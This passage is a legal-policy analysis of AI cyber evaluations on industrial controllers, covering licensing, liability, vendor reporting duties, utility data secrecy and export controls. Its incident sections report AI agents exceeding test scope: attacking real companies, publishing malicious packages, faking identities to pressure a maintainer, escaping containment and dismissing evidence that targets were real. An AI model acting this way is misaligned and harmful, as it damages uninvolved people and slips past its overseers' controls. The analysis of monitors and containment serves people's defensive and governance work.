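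The exemption used to be narrower. An earlier version, reproduced in the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, applied only if the research broke no other law. The computer scientists Felten and Halderman petitioned the Copyright Office to remove that condition, the limit to certain kinds of device and the requirement for a "controlled" environment, because they thought the ambiguities discouraged legitimate research. The 2024 text has no list of devices and drops the word "controlled". A researcher who breaks another law, such as the anti-hacking statute, no longer loses the exemption but can still be liable under that law.

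The exemption does not cancel a licence either, so a researcher who bypasses a lock in Rockwell's firmware might meet every condition of the exemption and still breach the contract. Rockwell's ban on reverse engineering makes an exception for rights under the law, but its ban on bypassing protections does not. The exemption also covers only the act of circumvention. US law separately restricts the distribution of tools for breaking locks, so an evaluator may have to leave such tools out of a benchmark it publishes for others to repeat.

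The current exemption for security research runs until October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on 28 October that she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Security research should therefore be covered until October 2030, but the Librarian has not yet issued the final rule.

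European law overrides some licence terms, which helps explain why Siemens makes an exception for mandatory law. Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe, study or test how a program functions to work out the ideas behind it, while running or loading it as the licence allows. A contract cannot take this right away. The user may also decompile a program (turn it back into something close to readable source code), but only as far as necessary to make another program work with it, and may not use the information for anything else.

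A European evaluator can be more confident than the licence alone would allow that it may run a PLC, send it commands and watch how it responds. It may also be able to decompile part of the software to build a simulator that communicates with the PLC, if the vendor has not made the necessary information available. Decompiling firmware to find a way to break in is much harder to justify, because the purpose is not to make two programs work together.

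### The AI developer's permission

Even with the equipment vendor's agreement, an outside evaluator usually also needs permission from the company whose model it is testing. When Anthropic revised its usage policy in 2025, it spelled out a ban on using its models to compromise computers, networks and infrastructure, but still allowed work such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. An evaluator that owns the PLC on its bench can give that consent itself, but if the PLC is borrowed, the consent has to come from the lender.

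Even a permitted test may not be informative. Developers train models to refuse requests for attacks, and may add filters that block them. A refusal and a failed attack both count as no success, so a model could score badly even though it is able to do the damage. To measure what the model can do, the evaluator needs a version with these safeguards relaxed, which only the developer can provide if it keeps the model on its own servers. The evaluator should leave the safeguards on when measuring what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

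Copyright law offers little help to an evaluator that an AI developer turns away, because an exemption from its ban on circumventing access controls would not reopen an account the developer had closed. In 2024 researchers sought such an exemption for studying the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the idea, but the Copyright Office refused it, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the subject was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban.

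The two permissions can also conflict. An agent that reads a vendor's manuals or program files during a test sends their contents to the AI developer's servers, unless the model runs on the evaluator's own computers. Under Rockwell's terms, that could count as disclosing confidential information to a third party. The vendor's permission therefore has to cover what the model reads as well as what it does to the PLC. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, on its own computers, and would then have no account to lose. But the developer of a closed model could not learn from the results whether its own next release is dangerous.

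## Liability for damage and for what a test reveals

A waterworks or vendor that has every permission it needs to join a test may still refuse because of the possible consequences. The test could wreck a controller, halt a process, injure someone or let an AI agent get into outsiders' computers. It could also reveal a flaw in the vendor's product. Once an evaluator tells the vendor about the flaw, the vendor may have to report it, repair it or explain in court why it did neither.

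Broken equipment is the easiest of these harms to settle, because a controller like the one Forescout destroyed has a price. The cost is much harder to predict when an agent strays outside the test, as happened in 2026 to several of the best-equipped testers in the field.

### AISI's July test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two simulated networks, on which seven models made 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

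In the worst episode, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that alert people rather than a technical barrier prevented it.

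The agents did not have to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and the prompts did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that the agents went beyond their assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution inside the exercise. The error cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also strayed in some runs with correct instructions.

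The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

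### Anthropic's open connection

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's models got it by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in environments built by Irregular, an outside company. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

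Irregular gave one fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In a third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

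Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

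In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The later assessment revised that explanation. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet. In one experiment, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

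Lending equipment for such a test calls for both closing the open connection and adding barriers that hold whatever the model concludes, because the model could also reason its way into continuing.

Anthropic paused outside evaluators' cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under conditions listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. Evaluators should verify this before each evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement that there is no internet may turn out to be false. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of scope.

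Anthropic also tested its monitors on the earlier incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

AI models can get out of even a deliberately closed test environment. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested several models in July in an environment whose only link to the outside was third-party software that acted as a go-between. The models found a flaw in that software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days.

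### Keeping an agent away from real plants

AISI and Anthropic report attacks on ordinary computers and online services but none on industrial equipment. A test that uses a real plant's files could put such equipment at greater risk. Network drawings and control programs may contain the plant's name, its addresses and details of the vendor's remote-support connection. Opus 4.7 targeted a real company because of little more than a shared name, and an agent that escaped with a waterworks' files would have far more information about the waterworks. The evaluator can replace the names, addresses and passwords and leave the control logic unchanged, which should keep the test nearly as realistic.

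Testing a closed model against a PLC on a bench requires an internet connection for the model, though not for the PLC. The evaluator can restrict that connection to the model's traffic, or avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

Another useful precaution is the hidden script that Zhou and colleagues ran before their tests to prove that each harmful state was reachable. They did this so that an agent's failure could not be blamed on an impossible task. The check also guards against a danger identified by both AISI and Anthropic, that agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way round it.

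METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers restrain models under test mainly with other AI systems or instructions in the prompt (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). An asset owner can reasonably ask for a barrier that depends on neither, such as a test network with no cable or radio link to any working plant.

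### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

If an agent corrupts a borrowed PLC, the contract between the lender and the evaluator normally decides who pays. Liability is harder to assign when several parties contributed to the loss. In Anthropic's case, one company wrote the prompts, another built the environment, and either could have noticed the open connection. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sound way to run an engineering review, but it does not settle who owes money. A test on plant equipment could add a vendor, an integrator and a waterworks to the dispute.

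The parties can shift losses among themselves in advance. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, often including claims from outsiders. A liability cap limits what one party can owe another. Suppose an evaluator borrows a PLC from a waterworks under a contract that caps the evaluator's liability at €500,000. The evaluator's agent gets out through a support connection the waterworks forgot to remove, and does €2 million of damage at a neighbouring utility.

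The neighbour never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit its claim. The neighbour can sue anyone whose carelessness contributed to the damage, including the waterworks. If the waterworks has to pay the whole €2 million, it could recover only a quarter of that from the evaluator under a capped indemnity. It could recover everything under an uncapped one, but only if the evaluator has the money or the insurance, and few university groups could pay such a sum without insurance.

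An evaluator should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage that an autonomous agent does outside its intended target, and a lender should ask to see the answer. Insurance and indemnities only determine who pays for a loss. Isolating the test network makes a loss less likely, so it should also make an indemnity easier to negotiate.

A lender also needs prompt notice of any incident. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* suggests checking whether contracts with model providers and evaluation companies require notice of incidents that start in their systems and reach the client's. The law firm points out that the party that caused an incident often holds the main records of it. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August. A waterworks that lends equipment to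 an evaluator may have no contract with the AI developer, so the evaluator would have to promise to pass on any warning.

### Negligence

Someone who has no contract with the tester would most likely sue for negligence, according to the legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. They would have to show that the tester failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that negligence may fit these incidents better than anti-hacking law, because OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards but nobody there intended to break into Hugging Face.

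Each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to plead ignorance. Anthropic's published conditions for outside evaluators could have the same effect. They are not law, but a claimant can now cite them and ask why an evaluator skipped a listed precaution.

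Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that, under a recent California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot escape civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The word "used" probably covers an outside evaluator as well as the developer.

The first lawsuits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public-interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group said the incident had diverted its work and resources, and asked for a court order against such conduct. In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

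California filed its own case days later. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and the suits target AI developers rather than outside evaluators or companies that lend equipment. A vendor's lawyer will still notice that the claimants treat testing itself as wrongful.

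### Anti-hacking law

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to computers and lets victims sue for their losses. An asset owner that agrees to a test on its own PLC authorises the evaluator to access that PLC, but this consent may not cover a vendor's online service that the PLC connects to. Alston & Bird describe a dispute in which an AI shopping agent used customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission. A court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims because Amazon had expressly withdrawn its permission. The court's order against the agent's developer is on hold during an appeal. By the same logic, a waterworks probably cannot authorise an agent to enter its vendor's servers.

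No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside systems could count as reckless. However, the provision they rely on applies recklessness only to the damage. It still requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, so a prosecutor would first have to show that the evaluator intended the access.

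Two older cases could help the prosecutor. In 1991 an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread and caused damage without further direction from its creator. Thirty years later, a court accepted that Porsche might have had the necessary intent when it accessed a car's system to install a remote update, even though it did not intend the resulting damage.

Alston & Bird think that liability depends largely on the instructions. If a person tells an agent to break into a plant without permission, the agent is a tool and that person has the intent. If the instructions are vague, a court may ask whether a break-in was foreseeable. Intent is hardest to prove when an agent with a defined task goes somewhere nobody expected, though earlier warnings or disabled safety controls would weaken the claim that nobody expected it. Anthropic's prompts set a goal without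 limiting where the agent could look for it, so an evaluator that copied them today would find it hard to claim that the result was a surprise.

British law may leave a larger gap. Mishcon de Reya note that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and that it is unclear how the Act would treat someone who negligently or recklessly released a dangerous system. An evaluator in Britain may therefore face a smaller criminal risk than one in the United States, but this does not help a waterworks get compensation.

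Law firms have an interest in making new risks sound serious to potential clients, but in this case the AI companies share some of the concern. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording who approved each reduction in safeguards, what risks they considered and which containment measures they relied on. An evaluator that keeps such a record has evidence against a charge of recklessness, and a lender can ask to read the record before handing over a controller.

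### What a vendor must report

In a successful test, an agent may find an unknown flaw in a PLC. Vendors used to decide largely for themselves whether to tell a government about such flaws. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) explains how the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has changed this for products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to use a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security (ENISA, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*).

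According to *Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and incidents to ENISA*, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. It then has 14 days to send a final report on the remedy.

A laboratory finding alone should not trigger this reporting deadline. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces the legal definition of an actively exploited flaw, which requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" it. An evaluator that attacks its own PLC with the vendor's knowledge is not a malicious actor. SAFECode, an industry group for software security, advises that a researcher's report does not automatically make a flaw actively exploited. The vendor may still report the flaw voluntarily.

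Events after the test can change this. A vendor that hears about a flaw from an evaluator will probably check its customer reports for signs of it. If it finds that hackers have already used the flaw against a power company, it has 24 hours to send the warning. The vendor could easily find such a case, given that hackers were already using AI against Siemens controllers in August.

The definition is harder to apply if an escaped agent uses the flaw at a real plant. Nobody involved would have meant any harm, so it is unclear whether "malicious actor" would cover the agent or the people running it. The vendor might have to report the event as a severe incident either way, and it would have very little time to take legal advice.

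Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the reporting duty covers products whenever they went on sale, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. This matters for control equipment because plants often keep it for decades. The duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and the Act does not require manufacturers to search their old products for flaws. A vendor may therefore have some reason to keep evaluators away from a discontinued PLC, because learning of attacks on it could trigger the duty to report.

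Vendors may also worry that a report to one authority will spread. The platform passes notifications on, and the European Commission lists a separate legal act on when national response teams may withhold them. Skadden expects the new duty to increase pressure on companies to fix flaws and to tell customers and other governments about them.

### Repair and the courts

The duty to repair is narrower than the duty to report. Addleshaw Goddard note that the Act's rules on handling flaws apply only during a product's support period, and that those rules generally don't cover products sold before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. The Act may therefore not require a vendor that lends a current controller to repair a flaw the test reveals. Its customer contracts might still require a repair, and most vendors would want to make one.

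For a supported product sold after that date, the vendor could have to repair a flaw found in the laboratory even though the finding did not have to be reported. The evaluator could still keep the old version on an isolated bench while the vendor repaired its customers' controllers.

The Act's duties fall on manufacturers, so they will not usually apply to a waterworks that runs a control program only in its own plant. A test could still create a problem for the waterworks. If an evaluator found that a protective trip acted too late, as in PLCBench's heating process, the waterworks might need to shut down the plant to correct the trip, and would be running the plant with a known weakness until then.

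If someone is hurt during that time, the test report is dated evidence of what the owner knew, and of what the vendor knew if it received a report and did nothing. A written warning makes a company's carelessness much easier to prove. The report can also help a company that acted on it show that it warned its customers or changed a setting within days. The main legal risk comes from commissioning a test without the staff or budget to deal with the results.

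### Declining to test

A vendor might conclude that it is safer not to test, and in a narrow sense it is. The EU's reporting duty depends on what the vendor knows, and a vendor that hasn't tested has no test report to produce in court. It also avoids any claim over damage during a test.

Refusing a test does not remove the flaw, however. If an attacker finds it first, the vendor still faces claims from injured customers and has lost time it could have spent on a repair. Where product liability law does not require proof of carelessness, ignorance is a weak defence. Even in a negligence case, a court can ask what a careful manufacturer would have found. Ignorance becomes harder to defend as AI makes flaws easier to find and public agencies warn about attacks on the same equipment.

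In a discussion of anti-hacking law, Alston & Bird describe the US doctrine of wilful blindness, under which someone who avoids confirming what they already suspect may be treated as having known it. A company would not meet that standard simply by turning down an evaluator's request. An internal email advising against a test because it would probably confirm a suspected flaw would be much more damaging.

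The argument against refusing is therefore stronger for liability after an attack than for reporting duties. It supports some kind of testing, but not necessarily an outside test of an AI model. A vendor can search for flaws in its own laboratory, where it controls the results and no agent from another company can escape. Schneier calls not testing what AI models can do "the stupidest thing to do", because attackers will use them regardless. But he is talking about society's need to know, and a vendor's lawyer represents the vendor. An evaluator that wants the vendor's help has to offer something the vendor's own laboratory cannot provide, such as early access to a model that attackers do not yet have.

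## Secrecy rules for plant data and export rules for technology

An asset owner that accepts the legal risks of a test may still be barred from sharing its drawings and control programs. US rules restrict who may see some of this material, and export law can apply when a controller, its source code or the AI model goes to another country. Both sets of rules predate AI model testing, so owners often have to work out for themselves how the rules apply.

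### What the secrecy rules cover

The most detailed rules concern the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the companies that run high-voltage lines and larger power stations. These standards protect BES Cyber System Information (BCSI), where BES stands for bulk electric system. The definition, given in *BCSI in the Cloud* (Kitchens, 2024), covers information about a grid control system that someone could use to break into it or threaten its security, but excludes device names and single network addresses without context. A list of circuit breakers is therefore not BCSI on its own, but a drawing that ties each breaker to an address and a function probably is.

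Two other US categories apply to information the government holds: critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees, and protected critical infrastructure information (PCII), which owners voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

| Category | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| BCSI | A utility's information about its grid control systems that could help an attacker | People the utility authorises because they need it |
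| CEII | Detailed design, engineering or vulnerability information about energy infrastructure, held by FERC or the Department of Energy | Outsiders who show a need and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| PCII | Non-public security information about any critical infrastructure, given voluntarily to DHS | Trained government staff and contractors who need it |

Only the BCSI rules require the utility to keep control of its own copies. An owner that has sent a network drawing to DHS as PCII can still show its own copy to an evaluator. An evaluator that doesn't work for a government usually can't get that drawing from DHS. It can apply to FERC for CEII, but FERC's files are more likely to contain transmission maps and dam drawings than the program in a particular PLC. The evaluator therefore has to get most of what a realistic test needs from the owner.

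NERC's standards don't apply to water utilities, so federal law gives them more freedom to share their files than electric utilities have. Their contracts and state law may still restrict sharing, and they have less guidance on how to do it safely.

### Plant data in a hosted model

An agent that runs on a closed model sends everything it reads to the AI developer's servers. NERC's *Usage of Cloud Solutions for BES Cyber System Information (BCSI)* (2023) explains how a utility can keep protected information on another company's computers. Its approach also applies to AI models, though it does not mention them. Under NERC's standards, a person has access to BCSI only if they can both obtain it and use it, so a technician who can copy an encrypted file but has no key does not have access.

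This helps with storage more than with AI. A model normally has to process data in readable form, so the drawing is no longer encrypted somewhere on the developer's side. Energy Central's *Here’s what I think the three “BCSI requirements” mean*, by the grid-security blogger Tom Alrich, describes the same problem with some ordinary hosted software, which cannot work on encrypted data.

Under NERC's guidance, a provider's staff may have no access to the information, temporary access that the utility approves each time, or standing access. An AI developer might promise no access, but it would need to check whether its own safety procedures allow that. Developers review conversations that look like misuse, and a test in which a model attacks a substation is likely to prompt a review. Temporary access with a record of each session may be more realistic. If the developer rents its servers from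 a cloud company, the utility also has to consider access by that company's staff.

The utility must also review access at least every 15 months and remove a departing person's access by the end of the next calendar day. The provider can do this on the utility's behalf, and outside audit reports count as evidence under the guidance that it does. A large AI developer can manage these conditions, but a small evaluator might find them burdensome.

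There is a conflict over how long to keep the records. Alrich thinks the rule on wiping storage media before disposal also applies to cloud providers. But AISI and Anthropic searched old transcripts to find out how often their agents had attacked real systems, so deleting transcripts right after a test would be a mistake. The evaluator could keep encrypted transcripts while the utility holds the key.

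NERC's guidance lists service agreements on confidentiality among the methods a utility can use to protect BCSI, but Alrich doubts that any auditor would accept one as adequate. Alrich sees encryption and control of the keys as the only serious options. If Alrich is right, a utility that sends BCSI to a hosted model has a weak defence, because encryption does not protect the text while the model processes it.

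Utilities have been cautious. Revised standards have allowed BCSI in the cloud since January 2024, but Alrich sees little use of this option beyond one product that utilities had already adopted. He blames a lack of official guidance, and has heard of no utility cited for breaking the new rules. This is one commentator's impression, but the caution is likely to continue. Mejia writes in *Grid Transformation* that the 2026 compliance monitoring plan covers storing BCSI in the cloud, so the first utility to send its drawings to a hosted model can expect to be questioned about it. NERC's draft *Primer for Cloud and BCSI Protection* (2025) contains more advice but is not binding.

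The standards define access in terms of individuals, and a model is not an individual. A separate post on Energy Central argues that NERC should never let AI agents count as people who have passed a background check, because nobody can fully audit a model or be sure they have fixed it. This is a good argument against giving an agent control of a working substation, but it matters less on an isolated bench, where the utility's main concern is who can read the files afterwards.

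A utility can avoid most of these questions by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But the models evaluators most need to test are usually the best closed ones, so changing the data is often more useful.

### Sanitising a plant configuration

Sanitising means removing or replacing the details that identify a plant or help someone get into it. NERC's guidance lists data masking and anonymisation among the possible protections but gives no worked examples, so the waterworks with one tank and one pump serves as one here.

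The easiest details to replace are the town's name, the engineers' names in the program's comments, passwords, security certificates and the address of the vendor's remote-support connection, because the simulated process does not depend on them. If the test is meant to check whether an agent can find a password left in a file, the owner can put an invented one in the same place. Invented domain names should be ones reserved for examples, which nobody can register. Otherwise the target could share an address with a real company, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

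Labels need more care because the same pump appears in the control program, on the operator screen, in the network drawing and in the historian, and its new name has to match in all four. The new name should also still describe the equipment. "Pump 3, north reservoir" can become "Pump 3, reservoir B" with little loss, but if it becomes "X7741", the agent loses a clue that a real intruder would have. Such clues could matter, since extra process readings helped PLCBench's agents, but this is only loose evidence because readings differ from labels.

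Numbers can identify a plant too. An engineer who knows the region might recognise a waterworks from the size of its tank. To disguise the plant, the owner can scale the tank's volume and flow rate by the same factor, which keeps the timing the same. A 500-cubic-metre tank that fills at 50 cubic metres an hour takes ten hours, and so does an 800-cubic-metre tank that fills at 80. The agent then faces much the same control problem with the altered figures.

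Sanitising a plant's file does not work for the protective limits. A gap like the one in PLCBench's single-tank process, where the protection acted only after the harm had begun, is the most useful number in a real plant's file to both an evaluator and an attacker. The test no longer shows whether that plant is safe if the owner changes the number, but leaving it unchanged keeps a real weakness in the sanitised file, although an outsider would first have to work out which plant it belongs to.

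The owner can check the sanitised copy on site and send only that copy to the evaluator. The owner's engineers write a script that causes a known accident in a simulation of the original plant, then run the equivalent script on the sanitised copy. If a tank overflows after 40 minutes in one simulation but never overflows in the other, the sanitising has changed something important.

Neither PLCBench nor CritBench measured how much sanitising changes an agent's score, so the loss of realism is still a matter of judgement. It is also unclear whether a sanitised substation file is still BCSI, because the definition depends on whether someone could use the information to threaten the real system, and a utility and its auditor might disagree on that.

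### Compliance breaches and public records

A realistic test of a power station can also reveal rule violations. An agent might find a forgotten remote connection that the utility should have documented and controlled. The maximum penalty for violating a NERC standard is more than $1 million a day, although most settlements are far smaller. A utility may reasonably worry that an evaluator's report will become evidence in an enforcement case.

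The evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing how the model performed on a sanitised copy and giving findings about the real site only to the owner. The owner would still have to deal with the breach, and may have to report it, but would learn about it from the evaluator rather than the press.

Owners also worry that what they tell a government will become public, as happened in 2014 with documents about one of the best-known experiments on industrial equipment. Threatpost reported that MuckRock, a site that publishes government records, had asked DHS in May for documents on Operation Aurora, a series of attacks on Google and other companies. DHS instead released hundreds of pages on a different Aurora, a project in which engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator with a cyber attack. The correspondence in MuckRock's *Operation Aurora* includes an official's message attaching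 the files as the final response to the request.

SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request* reports that some of the documents pointed to potentially vulnerable parts of US infrastructure. Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* is highly critical of the department but concedes that the vast majority of the documents were of little interest. The exceptions were several pages that officials had previously marked "For Official Use Only".

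Staff use that marking to decide how to handle a document, but it does not by itself exempt the document from the public-records law. PCII is exempt, and the law also bars its direct use in civil lawsuits if the owner submitted it in good faith. But an exemption works only if the official answering a request recognises what is in the file. An owner is safer giving an agency test results without the underlying drawings.

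Many US waterworks belong to cities and are subject to state public-records laws. If an evaluator leaves a report with one of them, someone could request the report under those laws. States commonly exempt security information, but the exemptions differ, so the waterworks should check its state's law before accepting the report.

### The law on sharing cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection to companies that share technical information about threats. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Act exempts this information from public-records requests, limits liability for sharing it and preserves legal privilege. The law firm Hunton says the Act also restricts how regulators may use the information.

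The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. An indicator can be a security flaw or a method of exploiting one, so a report on how an agent took over a PLC could qualify. A waterworks' entire control program probably would not, because most of it describes how the plant works rather than a threat. The Act also doesn't excuse a breach that a regulator discovers in its own audit.

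The protection may soon end. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. A stopgap bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, confirmed in November that the stopgap was in force and reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension through 2035. A long-term renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, will accept one only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

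Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected after the Act expires. But a test that starts before the expiry date may find a flaw after it, when the Act may no longer protect newly shared information. Until Congress passes a longer renewal, a contract that runs for a year or more should include its own protections for shared findings.

### When a transfer counts as an export

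Export law governs where technology goes and who receives it. Tech Policy Press notes that US controls have long covered software, source code and non-public technical data as well as physical goods. For example, emailing a PLC's source code to France is an export, just as mailing the PLC itself would be.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the US "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release either. A French engineer in a US laboratory can therefore normally watch a PLC run and use its firmware, but showing the engineer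 the firmware's source code could be an export to France.

EU law has no general equivalent of this rule. A German vendor that shows source code to a Japanese visitor in Munich has not exported it. Letting the same person open the code from Tokyo is an export, because the EU definition includes making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union. Most transfers between member states need no licence.

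Whether an export needs a government licence depends on the item's classification, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Ordinary PLCs usually fall into the US catch-all class for unlisted goods or a lightly controlled class for products with encryption. An evaluator can normally send one to Germany, France or Japan without a licence. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to blacklisted companies or for military use. PLCs are sold widely enough that Zhou and colleagues, a team from China and Britain, could use four purchased ones.

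Export controls cover some equipment that looks ordinary, such as frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors and are common in factories. A converter that can run precisely at 600 hertz or more may need an export licence because it could drive centrifuges for enriching uranium. The vendor can usually supply a product's export classification on request, so the evaluator should ask for it before agreeing to ship anything. The vendor's software licence may still forbid a transfer that export law allows.

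A report on a flaw can also count as technology if it contains non-public details that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item. Published information generally falls outside US and EU controls. Publishing a finding may therefore be easier under export law than sending it privately to a few foreign researchers, even when private sharing is safer.

### Controls on intrusion software

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict exports of certain hacking tools. The EU and the United States each have a version of this control, and the US one took effect in 2022. Both versions define intrusion software roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

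The controls cover products specially designed to create, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. An agent like those in PLCBench is unlikely to be affected because it defeats no protection. Forescout's exploit for the WAGO controller is closer to the definition of intrusion software, and a detailed explanation of how to build it might count as controlled technology. The program around an AI agent could also be a listed product if its makers specially designed it to write and launch such exploits. A general-purpose agent that can do this is less likely to count.

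Security researchers objected that the original control would interfere with repairing security flaws, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. An evaluator in Texas can use this exemption to send a German vendor a full account of how an agent broke into its PLC.

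It fits model testing less well, because an evaluator that sends the same exploit to a university in Tokyo for testing other models is not trying to get the flaw fixed. The evaluator would need another legal basis, and US law often provides one through a licence exception for cyber security exports. The exception restricts exports to many recipients in countries such as China and Russia, and does not apply if the exporter knows that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. A test on a borrowed PLC has the owner's permission, so sharing between the United States, Europe and Japan should usually be possible. For exports from the EU, an EU-wide general licence covers most listed items sent to the United States or Japan, provided the exporter meets registration and reporting requirements.

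Export rules are more likely to delay a test between allied countries than to prevent it. An evaluator has to classify its tools and record who receives them, and may also need to pay for legal advice. A university group without an export-control office might decide to leave foreign partners out.

### Nuclear plants

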